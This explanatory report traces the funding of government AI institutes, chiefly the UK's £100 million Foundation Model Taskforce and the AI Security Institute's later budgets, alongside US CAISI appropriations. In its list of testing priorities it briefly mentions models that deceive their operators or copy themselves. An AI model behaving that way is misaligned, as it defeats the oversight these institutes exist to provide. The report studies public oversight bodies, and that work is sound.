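# Start-up funding for government AI taskforces and safety institutes

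## Government AI institutes and how public money reaches them

A government AI institute is a small public body that studies and tests the most capable AI systems. The UK government set up the first in April 2023 as a taskforce, a team formed quickly for a single job. It made the taskforce a permanent institute in November 2023, the same month the United States announced its own. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions with such a body by October 2024: the UK, the US, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Where it gives a budget, the amount is between $10 million and £100 million, over periods that vary by institute.

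### What the institutes do

The institutes work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The boundary moves with every new generation of models, and people dispute the term. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, acknowledges this. It was published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the institute, and it includes in the institute's scope some narrow, single-task systems with a high potential for harm. An overlapping term is "foundation model", which means a model that developers train on very large amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. The British taskforce took its first name from this term.

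Most of the technical work consists of evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. DSIT planned to start with four areas:

- misuse, such as whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical weapon
- effects on society, including manipulation and bias
- the strength of a system's safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them
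- loss of control, for instance a model's ability to deceive its operators or to copy itself.

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. It takes specialist staff, access to the model and a lot of compute, the computing power needed to train, run or test a model.

DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Araujo and colleagues found that the American and Japanese institutes also lack regulatory powers. If testers at such a body find a dangerous capability, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot block the release. The EU's AI Office is the exception among the early bodies because it regulates the AI market across the Union as well as running evaluations.

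An institute without legal powers depends on developers' goodwill for access. In 2023 the British institute was relying on a pledge by leading companies to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. In return, an institute can offer competent testing and, on some subjects, knowledge that private testers lack. DSIT argued that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive information. It added that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Whether a public body can do better depends largely on whom it can hire and what equipment it can use, so its budget matters more than it would for a regulator that could compel developers to cooperate.

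### From announcement to spending

Public money reaches an institute in three stages, and the sum can change at each one. First, a minister or legislator announces a sum, which is a non-binding political promise. Next, a department allocates the money in its budget or a legislature appropriates it. Finally, the institute spends the money on salaries and contracts, and the department's accounts record the spending some months after the financial year ends.

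A new body usually starts with initial funding called a seed budget. If it survives, it moves to a recurring budget, which the government plans to provide every year. Some support comes in kind rather than as cash, such as computing time, access to models and staff on loan. The British institute, for example, had priority use of a publicly funded supercomputing resource from the outset.

### The British route

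The British government makes most of its multi-year funding commitments in spending reviews, which set departments' budgets for several years at a time. Departments send bids to the Treasury, whose officials challenge them. Ministers then negotiate, and the chancellor issues settlement letters. *Spending reviews*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes this procedure and notes that it varies a lot between reviews.

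A spending review divides the predictable part of a department's spending into a resource budget for running costs and a capital budget for investment, according to the government's guide *What is a Spending Review?*, published in December 2024. DSIT counts research and development as capital, and the UK Space Agency's corporate staff costs sat in the capital budget until the agency merged into the department in April 2026, as DSIT (2026) explained in its memorandum to Parliament on the year's spending plans. An AI institute's capital budget may therefore pay for people. It may also be set further ahead, as in HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), which set resource budgets until 2028-29 and capital budgets until 2029-30.

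A spending review has no legal force. The Institute for Government calls it a "statement of intent", which takes effect only through the estimates, the requests for money that departments put to Parliament each year. According to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*, departments lay their main estimates in April or May, after the financial year has begun, and the bill that approves them typically becomes law by mid-July. An earlier vote funds departments until then, usually with 45% of the previous year's total. A second bill adjusts the sums towards the end of the financial year. Backbench MPs can propose cuts to the few estimates that come up for debate, but cannot propose increases.

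In this vote, Parliament approves totals for whole departments rather than budgets for bodies as small as an AI institute. DSIT asked for £15.2 billion of capital spending in 2026-27. Its memorandum lists £60 million of planned research and development for the AI Security Institute, but the figure is in a background table that DSIT supplied for a parliamentary committee and that "does not represent a firm spending commitment". The department can shift money between programmes during the year as underspends emerge. Departmental budgets can also grow between reviews, for example when the Treasury releases money from its reserve for emergencies and unforeseen needs, as the Institute for Government's *Departmental budgets* describes. The annual accounts report actual spending, which British officials call outturn. DSIT (2026) laid its accounts for the year to March 2026 before Parliament that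 July.

### The American route

The United States Congress authorizes programmes and funds them through separate laws. An authorization creates or continues an agency or programme, and may name a level of spending for it. An appropriation provides budget authority, which is permission to make commitments that the Treasury will later have to pay. Saturno and Lynch (2023) explain in *The Appropriations Process*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, that an authorization provides no funding by itself and that Congress has no duty to appropriate what it has authorized. Congress can also fund a body that no law has authorized, in which case the appropriation in effect serves as the authorization.

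The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The centre could spend that money only once an appropriations act provided it. For fiscal 2026 Congress had appropriated up to $10 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin backed amendments to raise the authorized level and thought the right figure might be higher still.

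A budget figure for a coming US fiscal year can come from the president's request, the House bill, the Senate bill or the enacted law, and these can differ widely. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The administration requested $854 million for all of NIST for fiscal 2027, less than half the $1,847 million Congress enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

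The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, but President Trump did not sign the act containing NIST's 2026 funding until 23 January 2026. Congress commonly covers such delays with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends funding at roughly the previous year's rate and usually bars agencies from starting new programmes. An established institute can operate on this funding for a while, but a new institute has no previous year's funding to extend.

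### "At least" and "up to"

American appropriations mostly arrive as lump sums that cover many activities, and Congress uses standard phrases to control how much goes to each. The standard guide to these phrases is *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006), published by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). "Not less than" or "at least" sets a minimum that the agency may not spend on anything else in the account. "Not to exceed" or "up to" sets a maximum but does not require the agency to spend anything. In 2002, for example, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, concluded that an appropriation of "not more than" $34 million for the United Nations Population Fund did not require the State Department to give the fund anything.

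For 2026, Congress called for NIST to spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" on work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. On an ordinary reading, NIST could give CAISI less than $10 million and still comply. The phrases come from the explanatory statement that accompanies the act, and GAO says such language binds an agency only if the act itself incorporates it. Agencies tend to follow it anyway because they have to ask the same committees for money again within a year.

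The qualifier "up to" is easily lost. House members asking for more money for NIST left it out when they wrote of "$10 million allocated" to CAISI, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

### One sum, several figures

The same public funding can be accurately described in very different ways. In a hypothetical case, a government announces £120 million over four years for a new AI institute. The finance ministry provides £40 million, and the science department provides £80 million by cutting a university grants programme. Hiring is slow, and the institute spends £12 million in its first year.

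| Way of stating the money | Figure |
|---|---|
| Total over four years | £120 million |
| Average for one year | £30 million |
| New money from the finance ministry | £40 million in all, or £10 million a year |
| Money moved from university grants | £80 million in all, or £20 million a year |
| Spending in the first year | £12 million |

Every line in the table is true. The institute's director can plan on £30 million a year, but the extra money the government is putting into research is £10 million. Governments routinely move money like this, within limits. In the United States, Congress controls how far agencies may shift funds between or within appropriations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* explains.

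The initial investment in the British taskforce was £100 million. In November 2023, DSIT promised the institute a separate yearly amount for the rest of the decade, equal to the taskforce's funding for 2024-25. The overview table by Araujo and colleagues gives the institute's funding as "£100 million until 2030", which a reader might misread as about £15 million a year. The same column lists a single year's money for the US and set-up funding for the EU and Singapore, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the countries.

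Four questions put such figures on the same footing:

1. **How much a year?** A multi-year total needs its period, and if possible the split between years. An "up to" needs to stay attached to its number.
2. **From which pot?** The money may be new to the department or come out of another programme, and it may sit in a capital or a running-cost budget. Contributions in kind belong in a separate column.
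3. **For what purpose?** A sum for "AI safety" can cover testing, research grants, computers or the use of AI in public services. The British taskforce had several of these jobs, and only its safety research and evaluations passed to the institute.
4. **On what condition of renewal?** DSIT made its yearly promise "subject to" the institute showing that it still needed that level of public funds. An American appropriation normally lasts one fiscal year, and Congress has to decide again.

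The main bodies, by the date on which each was announced, launched or designated:

- April 2023: Foundation Model Taskforce, UK (Frontier AI Taskforce from September 2023)
- November 2023: AI Safety Institute, UK (AI Security Institute, or AISI, from February 2025)
- November 2023: US AI Safety Institute (CAISI from June 2025)
- February 2024: Japan AI Safety Institute
- Early 2024: European AI Office
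- April 2024: Canadian AI Safety Institute
- May 2024: Digital Trust Centre, Singapore

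## The UK's £100 million taskforce of 2023

The British taskforce began as a plan to build and buy AI for the economy and public services. On 24 April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September the taskforce had the same funding but a new name, and it was hiring researchers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

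### The announcement of 24 April

*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK government press release of the same day, described the money as "initial start-up funding", which the taskforce would invest in foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement. Orders from public bodies were meant to create openings for British firms. The first pilots in public services would start within six months. The release did not give a period for the £100 million or a split between the two uses.

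The taskforce's £100 million came on top of about £900 million for compute from the March Budget. The larger sum was for an exascale supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for AI research. The taskforce did not hold this money, though ministers wanted the taskforce to help steer the investment towards foundation models. Because compute was funded separately, the taskforce would not have to buy a supercomputer out of its £100 million.

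Most of the government's reasons for the taskforce concerned AI adoption. It expected AI to add billions of pounds to GDP, and cited research suggesting that wide use of foundation models could triple the rate of national productivity growth. It also cited a forecast of a 7% rise in global GDP over a decade. These figures are for what might happen if whole economies adopted AI, and the release included no estimate of how much of that gain a £100 million taskforce could bring about. For public services, the government's examples were quicker diagnosis and drug discovery in healthcare, and more time for teachers to teach.

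Ministers also wanted "sovereign" national capabilities, so that public services could benefit from the technology. They did not define the word, which could have meant a British model, British computers or enough expertise to buy well. Ian Hogarth, who became the taskforce's chair in June, later made the argument more precisely in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry, *Large language models* (2023). An official who wants to run sensitive taxpayer data through a leading language model can either send it to a company such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or use a system that the government controls.

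In the April plan, safety was mainly a condition for growth. Donelan called the safety and reliability of AI systems "the greatest capability we can develop", because it would give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt them. The government also hoped that the UK would set a global standard for AI safety. But the release contained no plan for what later became the taskforce's main work, testing whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack.

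### An outside chair and a borrowed model

Hogarth's appointment followed on 18 June. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written a yearly report on the state of AI since 2018. He took the job unpaid, alongside his existing work, and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised that the taskforce would have "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Delegated authority allows a team to make decisions, and usually to commit money up to a limit, without asking a higher level of government each time.

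The Vaccine Taskforce is a useful test because the National Audit Office, the UK's public auditor, examined it closely. According to the office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the government created the taskforce in April 2020 because it worried that the civil service lacked some of the knowledge needed to secure vaccines quickly. The taskforce's chair set the strategy and reported directly to the prime minister. A senior official in the business department answered for the team's performance and reported to the department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

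The AI taskforce copied this arrangement closely. Hogarth had the direct line to the prime minister, while a senior official at DSIT oversaw the civil servants and reported to Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary and accounting officer. The two taskforces also brought in outsiders for similar reasons. When Hogarth arrived, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, who had paused a PhD to join.

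The AI taskforce's budget differed in kind from the Vaccine Taskforce's, most of which was for purchases. The business department asked for £5.2 billion for vaccines in June 2020. By December it expected to invest £6.2 billion up to 2022-23, or 62 times the AI taskforce's start-up funding, and had signed contracts with five companies for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. The National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) puts the funding available to the Vaccine Taskforce up to March 2022 at £4.6 billion, primarily for buying vaccines.

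| | Vaccine Taskforce | AI taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | £6.2 billion expected up to 2022-23 | £100 million, with no stated period |
| Cost of running the team | £91 million up to 2022-23 | Part of the £100 million |
| Staff | About 202 full-time equivalents after eight months, 80 of them from outside the civil service | 10 expert researchers after 11 weeks under Hogarth, plus civil servants |
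| Main use of the money | Vaccine doses and manufacturing | Infrastructure and procurement in the April plan; mainly recruitment by September |
| Spending rules | Raised limits and a faster approval process | The same Treasury controls as other DSIT spending |

The Vaccine Taskforce (second row) expected to spend £91 million on running costs, nearly as much as the AI taskforce's entire first budget. In effect, the government gave Hogarth enough money to run an organisation like the Vaccine Taskforce, but no equivalent of the purchasing fund it had been set up to spend.

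That fund gave the Vaccine Taskforce bargaining power. The taskforce depended on pharmaceutical companies to develop the vaccines, much as the AI taskforce depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. But the Vaccine Taskforce could place large orders before a regulator had approved any vaccine, and by December 2020 the business department had agreed £914 million in upfront payments, some of them non-refundable. The contracts also gave the companies some protection against legal claims over side effects, and four out of five set no cap on what the government might pay. Hogarth had no comparable order to place with a frontier AI company.

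For vaccines, the Treasury raised the business department's delegated authority from £70 million to £150 million per investment, and the Cabinet Office raised a separate limit on commercial purchases from £10 million to £50 million. For the largest proposals, the department cut its own decision time from four weeks to between seven and nine days, and a special panel of ministers reviewed them. A £100 million investment, equal to the AI taskforce's entire budget, would not have needed to go to the panel. The department still had to write a full business case for each investment.

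The AI taskforce does not appear to have had a raised spending limit. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government", but according to a background note it followed the same rules as the rest of government. Its spending came under the ordinary Treasury controls and would go into DSIT's annual accounts. The taskforce may still have moved faster than a normal team because the prime minister was interested in it. Unlike a raised spending limit, that authority is not written down and depends on one politician's attention.

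The two jobs also differed in how spending led to results. In April 2020 the business department counted about 190 potential vaccines in development, which it narrowed to a shortlist of 23. It planned to buy up to 12, knowing that some might fail and that it might have to write off part of the money. More money could buy more candidates, and everyone could recognise success when a regulator approved a vaccine and people received it. A testing team has no such end point, and it cannot easily work faster by spending more, because very few people know how to do the work.

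The comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce fitted the April plan better than what followed. Under that plan, the taskforce would invest in infrastructure and place orders for public services, which would have made it a buyer, though a small one. By the autumn Hogarth was running a research group that kept mostly the organisational structure of the Vaccine Taskforce model.

### From adoption to frontier risk

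The taskforce's purpose began to shift with Hogarth's appointment. In June the government still wrote of seizing opportunities, but it made safety research a key focus for the months before a global AI safety summit that the UK would host that autumn. It expected the research to inform international safety and security standards. Hogarth described AI safety as a field that had lacked resources while AI capabilities had accelerated.

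On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth now described its mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". He argued that a model better at writing software might increase cyber threats, and one better at modelling biology might increase biological threats. He wanted a neutral third party to develop the tests for these risks, so that companies would not be assessing their own models.

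The first seven members of the advisory board reflected the new priorities. Three held senior posts in British national security, including Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit.

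The taskforce officially kept its older aims. The UK government's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a statement to Parliament on 19 September, listed three jobs for it: developing safety research, strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses of frontier AI in the public sector. A week earlier, Hogarth had told the Lords that deciding the order of this work was "a sequencing challenge". He put national security first because the possible harm was large and people in the field were already warning about it. He also had a summit in seven weeks, and said that start-ups that try to do everything at once tend to achieve nothing.

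The later stages of the sequence never reached the taskforce. On 2 November, Donelan told the Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming the AI Safety Institute (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). DSIT kept the work on public-sector uses and British capability, the trade publication Civil Service World reported (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

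In December, Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), that a unit separate from the taskforce, set up by the Cabinet Office with Number 10, was looking at how to deploy AI in public services. When an MP asked whether public investment in compute was a first step towards a British large language model, she said it was not. The public-service pilots promised for the autumn do not appear in either of the taskforce's 2023 progress reports, the second of which came out six months after the April announcement.

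Official descriptions of the £100 million also changed. A written answer to Parliament, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as start-up funding to help keep the UK at the forefront of AI safety research. In its November paper on the new institute, DSIT called the taskforce the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. Both descriptions fit what the taskforce had become, but someone who read only these would think ministers had announced the money for safety in April, rather than for infrastructure and procurement.

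Such a change needs no new law, because Parliament votes only on departmental totals. This flexibility let the government redirect the money within weeks when its view of the risks changed. It also left Parliament without a fixed purpose to judge the spending against, as the Lords hearing showed.

### What the peers asked about the money

Hogarth appeared before the Lords committee on 12 September 2023, 11 weeks into the job. He said the taskforce's core objective was "state capacity", meaning the government's own ability to understand and assess AI. He argued that leading researchers had left universities over the previous decade for private companies that could give them more compute and data, so the state had lost its usual source of independent expertise.

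Baroness Harding asked how he intended to spend the money, and he replied that it would go mainly on recruiting expert AI researchers. She observed that £100 million "does buy you quite a lot of them" and asked how many he had. He said he had ten with real frontier expertise, ranging from people with PhDs to professors. He planned to hire many more, but companies were offering candidates ten times as much to stay in the private sector.

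The arithmetic supports Harding's doubt. If each researcher cost £250,000 a year, a generous assumption for a public body, the ten Hogarth had in September would cost £2.5 million a year, or £10 million over four years. His first progress report included a plan to enlarge the team tenfold. At the same rate, 100 researchers would cost £25 million a year and could use up the £100 million budget in four years.

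Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, returned to the point and said she assumed the £100 million was not all for salaries. Hogarth replied that he was only describing the spending so far. She then asked whether the public would get something for its money beyond a policy framework. He said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw a tangible benefit in daily life. His answer fairly stated his hopes, but it did not explain how the budget would be divided between staff, compute and contracts, or give any result that the committee could check a year later.

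Harding also questioned the mix of skills. The advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she thought the taskforce was hiring from a single discipline when important advances tend to happen where disciplines meet. Hogarth pointed to the security experts and to Stokes-Lampard, and asked for patience. Other witnesses at the hearing also had criticisms, including that the sum was too small.

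### How the team grew

The taskforce measured its progress by its researchers' combined years of experience. In June its only researcher had three years in frontier AI. The team's total reached 50 years by early September and 150 by 30 October, according to the taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), also by Hogarth. The measure captures seniority, which matters when a government starts with almost no expertise, but it is a weak guide to output. One professor with 20 years in the field counts for as much as ten people with two years each, and the total doesn't account for other commitments, such as the Oxford post that Yarin Gal kept while research director.

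An undated written answer on the website Parallel Parliament, given after the renaming, puts the number of researchers at 14. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had brought in 23 new researchers since October. By May, it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to its fourth progress report (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Early recruits included former DeepMind and Microsoft staff, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023.

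Persuading leading researchers to join had been the taskforce's hardest challenge. Hogarth conceded in the second progress report that the government "can't compete on compensation" and was competing on mission instead. Leading AI organisations offered prestige and the chance to learn as well as higher pay. The results suggest that the appeal to public service worked well enough to build a first team, but they are weaker evidence that it would retain those people, since most had been in government for less than a year.

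The taskforce used partnerships to bring in expertise its staff did not yet have, and by the end of October it had 11 partner organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, helped it assess risks just beyond the current frontier. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyber risks, and Apollo Research studied how people might lose control of AI systems. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. The progress reports do not give the value of any of these arrangements or show how much of the £100 million went to outside organisations.

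The taskforce also drew on equipment from other parts of government, working with Number 10's data science team so that its researchers had compute from the start. It then helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that formed the first part of the AI Research Resource. Taskforce staff would be able to run larger experiments on it.

The taskforce produced a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. They covered misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Donelan told MPs in December that the team had already evaluated some existing models, and that the next generation was not yet ready for testing. Six months after Hogarth's appointment, the taskforce was a working research group with some early results, but it had not yet tested a new generation of models before release.

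### The chair's investments

When a government hires from a small field, many of the experts will have financial interests in it. Hogarth had been an active investor in AI companies, some of which might gain or lose from the taskforce's work. Donelan defended the appointment by repeating a remark that everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. She argued that people with no connection to the industry would not have had the knowledge the taskforce needed.

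Munby handled Hogarth's conflicts of interest herself. She told MPs that officials first defined the taskforce's scope, and that she then went through every line of his portfolio with him. He agreed to sell all his holdings within that scope. In June, the government had said the scope included companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He would sell each holding at its value on the day of his appointment, so that he could not profit from a later rise. Munby said he did this at significant personal cost.

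Parliament could not check the details. At the September hearing, Stowell urged publication, and Hogarth welcomed the scrutiny but wanted to wait until the sales were complete. Stowell wrote to DSIT ten days later. Munby (2023) replied that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, that it was too commercially sensitive to publish, and that she was willing to meet to discuss the measures. The sales were still not all complete when the matter came up in the Commons in December. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, said the committee would just have to take Munby's word for it. Munby answered that this was how the process usually worked in government, and that running updates on large holdings in private companies could move their prices.

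The method was strict about financial gain, and Munby's concern about prices was reasonable. But Hogarth was choosing partners and priorities during those months, and nobody outside government could see which company interests he had given up and which he had kept. The UK government later published a register of his interests, which lists his roles as general partner at Plural and chair of the company Phasecraft, along with several other directorships.

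### Which years, and how much was spent

The April and June announcements gave no end date for the £100 million. Neither 2023 progress report contains a yearly budget or a figure for money spent. At the Lords hearing, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, spoke of "£100 million over five years", but he was an independent witness and the government's announcements do not support that period.

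The best official evidence suggests that the £100 million was for the financial years 2023-24 and 2024-25. The government announced it in April 2023, the first month of 2023-24, and the taskforce was recruiting that summer. When the government promised the institute yearly funding in November, it used the taskforce's 2024-25 funding as the benchmark, so the taskforce must have had an allocation for that year. DSIT's plans for 2024-25 were also still based on the 2021 spending review, which set budgets only up to March 2025.

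The £100 million would average £50 million a year over two years, or £20 million a year over Lawrence's five. The two-year period is more likely, but it is an inference, and even then the money may not have been split evenly.

At least some of the £100 million was transferred to DSIT from other departments, so it was not all new money for the government. DSIT (2024) listed transfers to support the April 2023 announcement among the changes since the 2021 spending review, in its memorandum to Parliament on that year's spending plans. It also recorded that several departments' contributions to the institute's capital budget rose by £6.5 million between 2023-24 and 2024-25. The memorandum does not give the total transferred or name the departments.

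The amount spent is harder to establish. Hogarth told the Lords what most of the early money was being spent on, but not the amount. The taskforce became the institute after about six months, partway through a financial year, so even a full-year figure in DSIT's accounts would combine the two bodies' spending.

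## The UK institute's yearly budget since November 2023

The government announced £100 million for the taskforce without a plan for funding after that. In November 2023, DSIT promised to continue the taskforce's 2024-25 funding for the new institute "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade". The money would come from the government's research and development (R&D) budget, which ministers were raising to £20 billion a year.

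DSIT did not state the yearly amount in pounds. The amount would be £50 million if the taskforce's money was split evenly over two years, but the taskforce spent much of its first year hiring and may have planned to spend more in its second.

DSIT also did not say who would judge whether the institute still needed the money, when, or by what measure. In practice, ministers and Treasury officials decide this in spending reviews, and a new government can decide differently. Sunak's Conservative government lost the general election eight months later, leaving Labour to decide whether to keep the promise.

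### The jobs that stayed in the department

When the institute took over the taskforce's safety work, DSIT kept the other two areas of work, public-sector uses of AI and British AI capability. DSIT did not publish how the money was divided.

Read literally, the promise gave the institute all of the taskforce's 2024-25 funding, so DSIT would have had to pay for the other two jobs from elsewhere. But DSIT may have meant only the funding for safety work. The difference is probably small, since Hogarth had told the Lords that the early money was being spent mainly on researchers.

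The two jobs that did not move to the institute later received far more money than it did. In the June 2025 spending review, the Labour government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British AI companies, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It also brought funding for digital projects across departments, which include AI tools for public services, to £1.9 billion. It allocated £240 million to the institute. The April 2023 plan to build and buy AI therefore continued, with separate funding on a larger scale.

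### From safety to security

At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, but the government announced no money for the team, so AISI presumably had to staff it from its existing budget.

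In 2023 DSIT defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and put both safety and security within the institute's scope. In the institute's new name, "security" has the broader meaning of protecting the country from people who use AI to do harm.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. Both were partly right, because weapons and cyberattacks had been among the first testing priorities. But DSIT had also planned to test models for biased outputs and perhaps to develop ways to find bias in training data. The government now said AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Some research on AI's effects on society continued. In October 2026 the institute's website featured its study of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject DSIT had listed under societal impacts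 in 2023.

The government's stated reasons for funding the institute changed more clearly than the institute's work did. In 2023 DSIT gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and expected its evidence to support international governance, with wider adoption of AI as a further benefit. In 2025 the government put national security and crime first, then economic growth. It argued that AISI would raise public confidence in AI, which would lead more people and firms to use it and help the economy grow. Donelan had made much the same argument for the taskforce in April 2023. The 2025 announcement did not mention loss of human control, which had been one of the institute's four testing priorities.

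The new case was probably easier to defend in a spending review, because every government accepts responsibility for national security and crime, and growth was central to Labour's programme. But the growth argument is hard to check, because the government did not estimate how much AISI's testing would raise confidence or adoption.

### A flat £60 million a year

AISI's £240 million was 12% of the £2 billion that Chancellor Rachel Reeves allocated in June 2025 to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI infrastructure, skills and companies. The total was more than double the £100 million of 2023, but it covered four years. In October DSIT (2025) published the yearly figures in its R&D plans: £66 million for 2025-26, then £60 million, or 9% less, in each of the four years to 2029-30.

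In a footnote, DSIT described the £60 million as enough to "maintain current operations". It did not explain why the same operations would cost £6 million less than the year before. The 2025-26 figure may include one-off costs such as equipment, but DSIT did not mention any.

A flat budget also buys less each year as prices rise. The table shows the plan in 2025-26 prices, assuming inflation at the Bank of England's 2% target and at 3%.

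| Financial year | Planned budget | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | £66 million | £66.0 million | £66.0 million |
| 2026-27 | £60 million | £58.8 million | £58.3 million |
| 2027-28 | £60 million | £57.7 million | £56.6 million |
| 2028-29 | £60 million | £56.5 million | £54.9 million |
| 2029-30 | £60 million | £55.4 million | £53.3 million |

By 2029-30 the budget would buy 16% less than in 2025-26 at 2% inflation, and 19% less at 3%. To keep the purchasing power of its £66 million, AISI would need about £277 million over the four years at 2% inflation or £284 million at 3%, which is £37 million to £44 million more than planned. The shortfall affects equipment less, because the £2 billion also covered a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, to which DSIT had promised the institute priority access.

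DSIT's overall R&D budget was due to grow faster than inflation. It would total £58.5 billion over the same four years, of which AISI's share is about 0.4%. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, would receive 13% more cash in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which backs high-risk projects, would more than double to £400 million, and DSIT said it would look for opportunities to add to it.

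Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's table, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU programmes get less cash at the end of the period than at the start. The EU contribution falls mainly because a temporary guarantee scheme is winding down and the UK expects a correction to its payments. So in October 2025, ministers wanted to keep AISI but did not treat it as a priority for growth.

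Whether this kept the 2023 promise depends on the taskforce's 2024-25 funding, which is unpublished. If it was £50 million, Labour more than kept the promise. Keeping up with inflation would require £55 million by 2029-30 at 2% a year, or £58 million at 3%, and AISI's £60 million is higher than both. If the taskforce had much more than half of its £100 million in 2024-25, AISI's budget could fall below the promised level, at least after inflation.

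The yearly figures could also change. DSIT called them a guide and said it would move money between years and "deprioritise" investments that did not deliver the expected outcomes. Officials can therefore keep applying a version of the 2023 condition to any R&D programme without waiting for a spending review. They can also use this flexibility to give AISI more money.

### Grants to outside researchers

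AISI spends some public money through other organisations. On 5 March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for researchers and non-profits anywhere in the world, with grants of up to £200,000 per project. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes it as the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute, a name AISI had adopted less than three weeks earlier.

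The fund's subjects included the misuse of AI, the protection of financial markets, healthcare and energy grids from AI failures, and ways for people to monitor autonomous AI systems and intervene when necessary. Research on loss of control therefore remained part of AISI's programme, even though ministers had left it out of their announcement in February. AISI gave priority to proposals that would not go ahead without its support.

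The government did not say which budget would pay for the fund. AISI led it and awarded the grants, which suggests that the money came from AISI's own budget. But DSIT also manages some R&D programmes itself and pays UK Research and Innovation to deliver others, so it could have held the money elsewhere. Applicants were due to hear within 12 weeks, so most payments would have fallen in 2025-26. If AISI paid, £5 million would be about 8% of its budget for that year.

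If AISI's grants come out of the £60 million, each new scheme leaves less for the staff and equipment it needs for its own testing. Grants are easier to cut than salaries, since AISI can decline to open another round without dismissing anyone. Outside researchers are therefore likely to be among the first affected when inflation reduces what a flat budget can buy.

### The extra £120 million

A year after DSIT published its plan for flat funding, the government announced an "additional £120 million investment" in AISI on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money was for testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards.

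The Treasury did not say which years the £120 million covers, so it cannot be converted into a yearly increase. The Treasury did give a rate of £10 million a year for a smaller item in the same package, a programme to study AI's effects on jobs. AISI's new money equals half of the £240 million already planned. If AISI receives all of the new money by March 2030, the money will more than make up for the cut and for inflation at the rates in the table.

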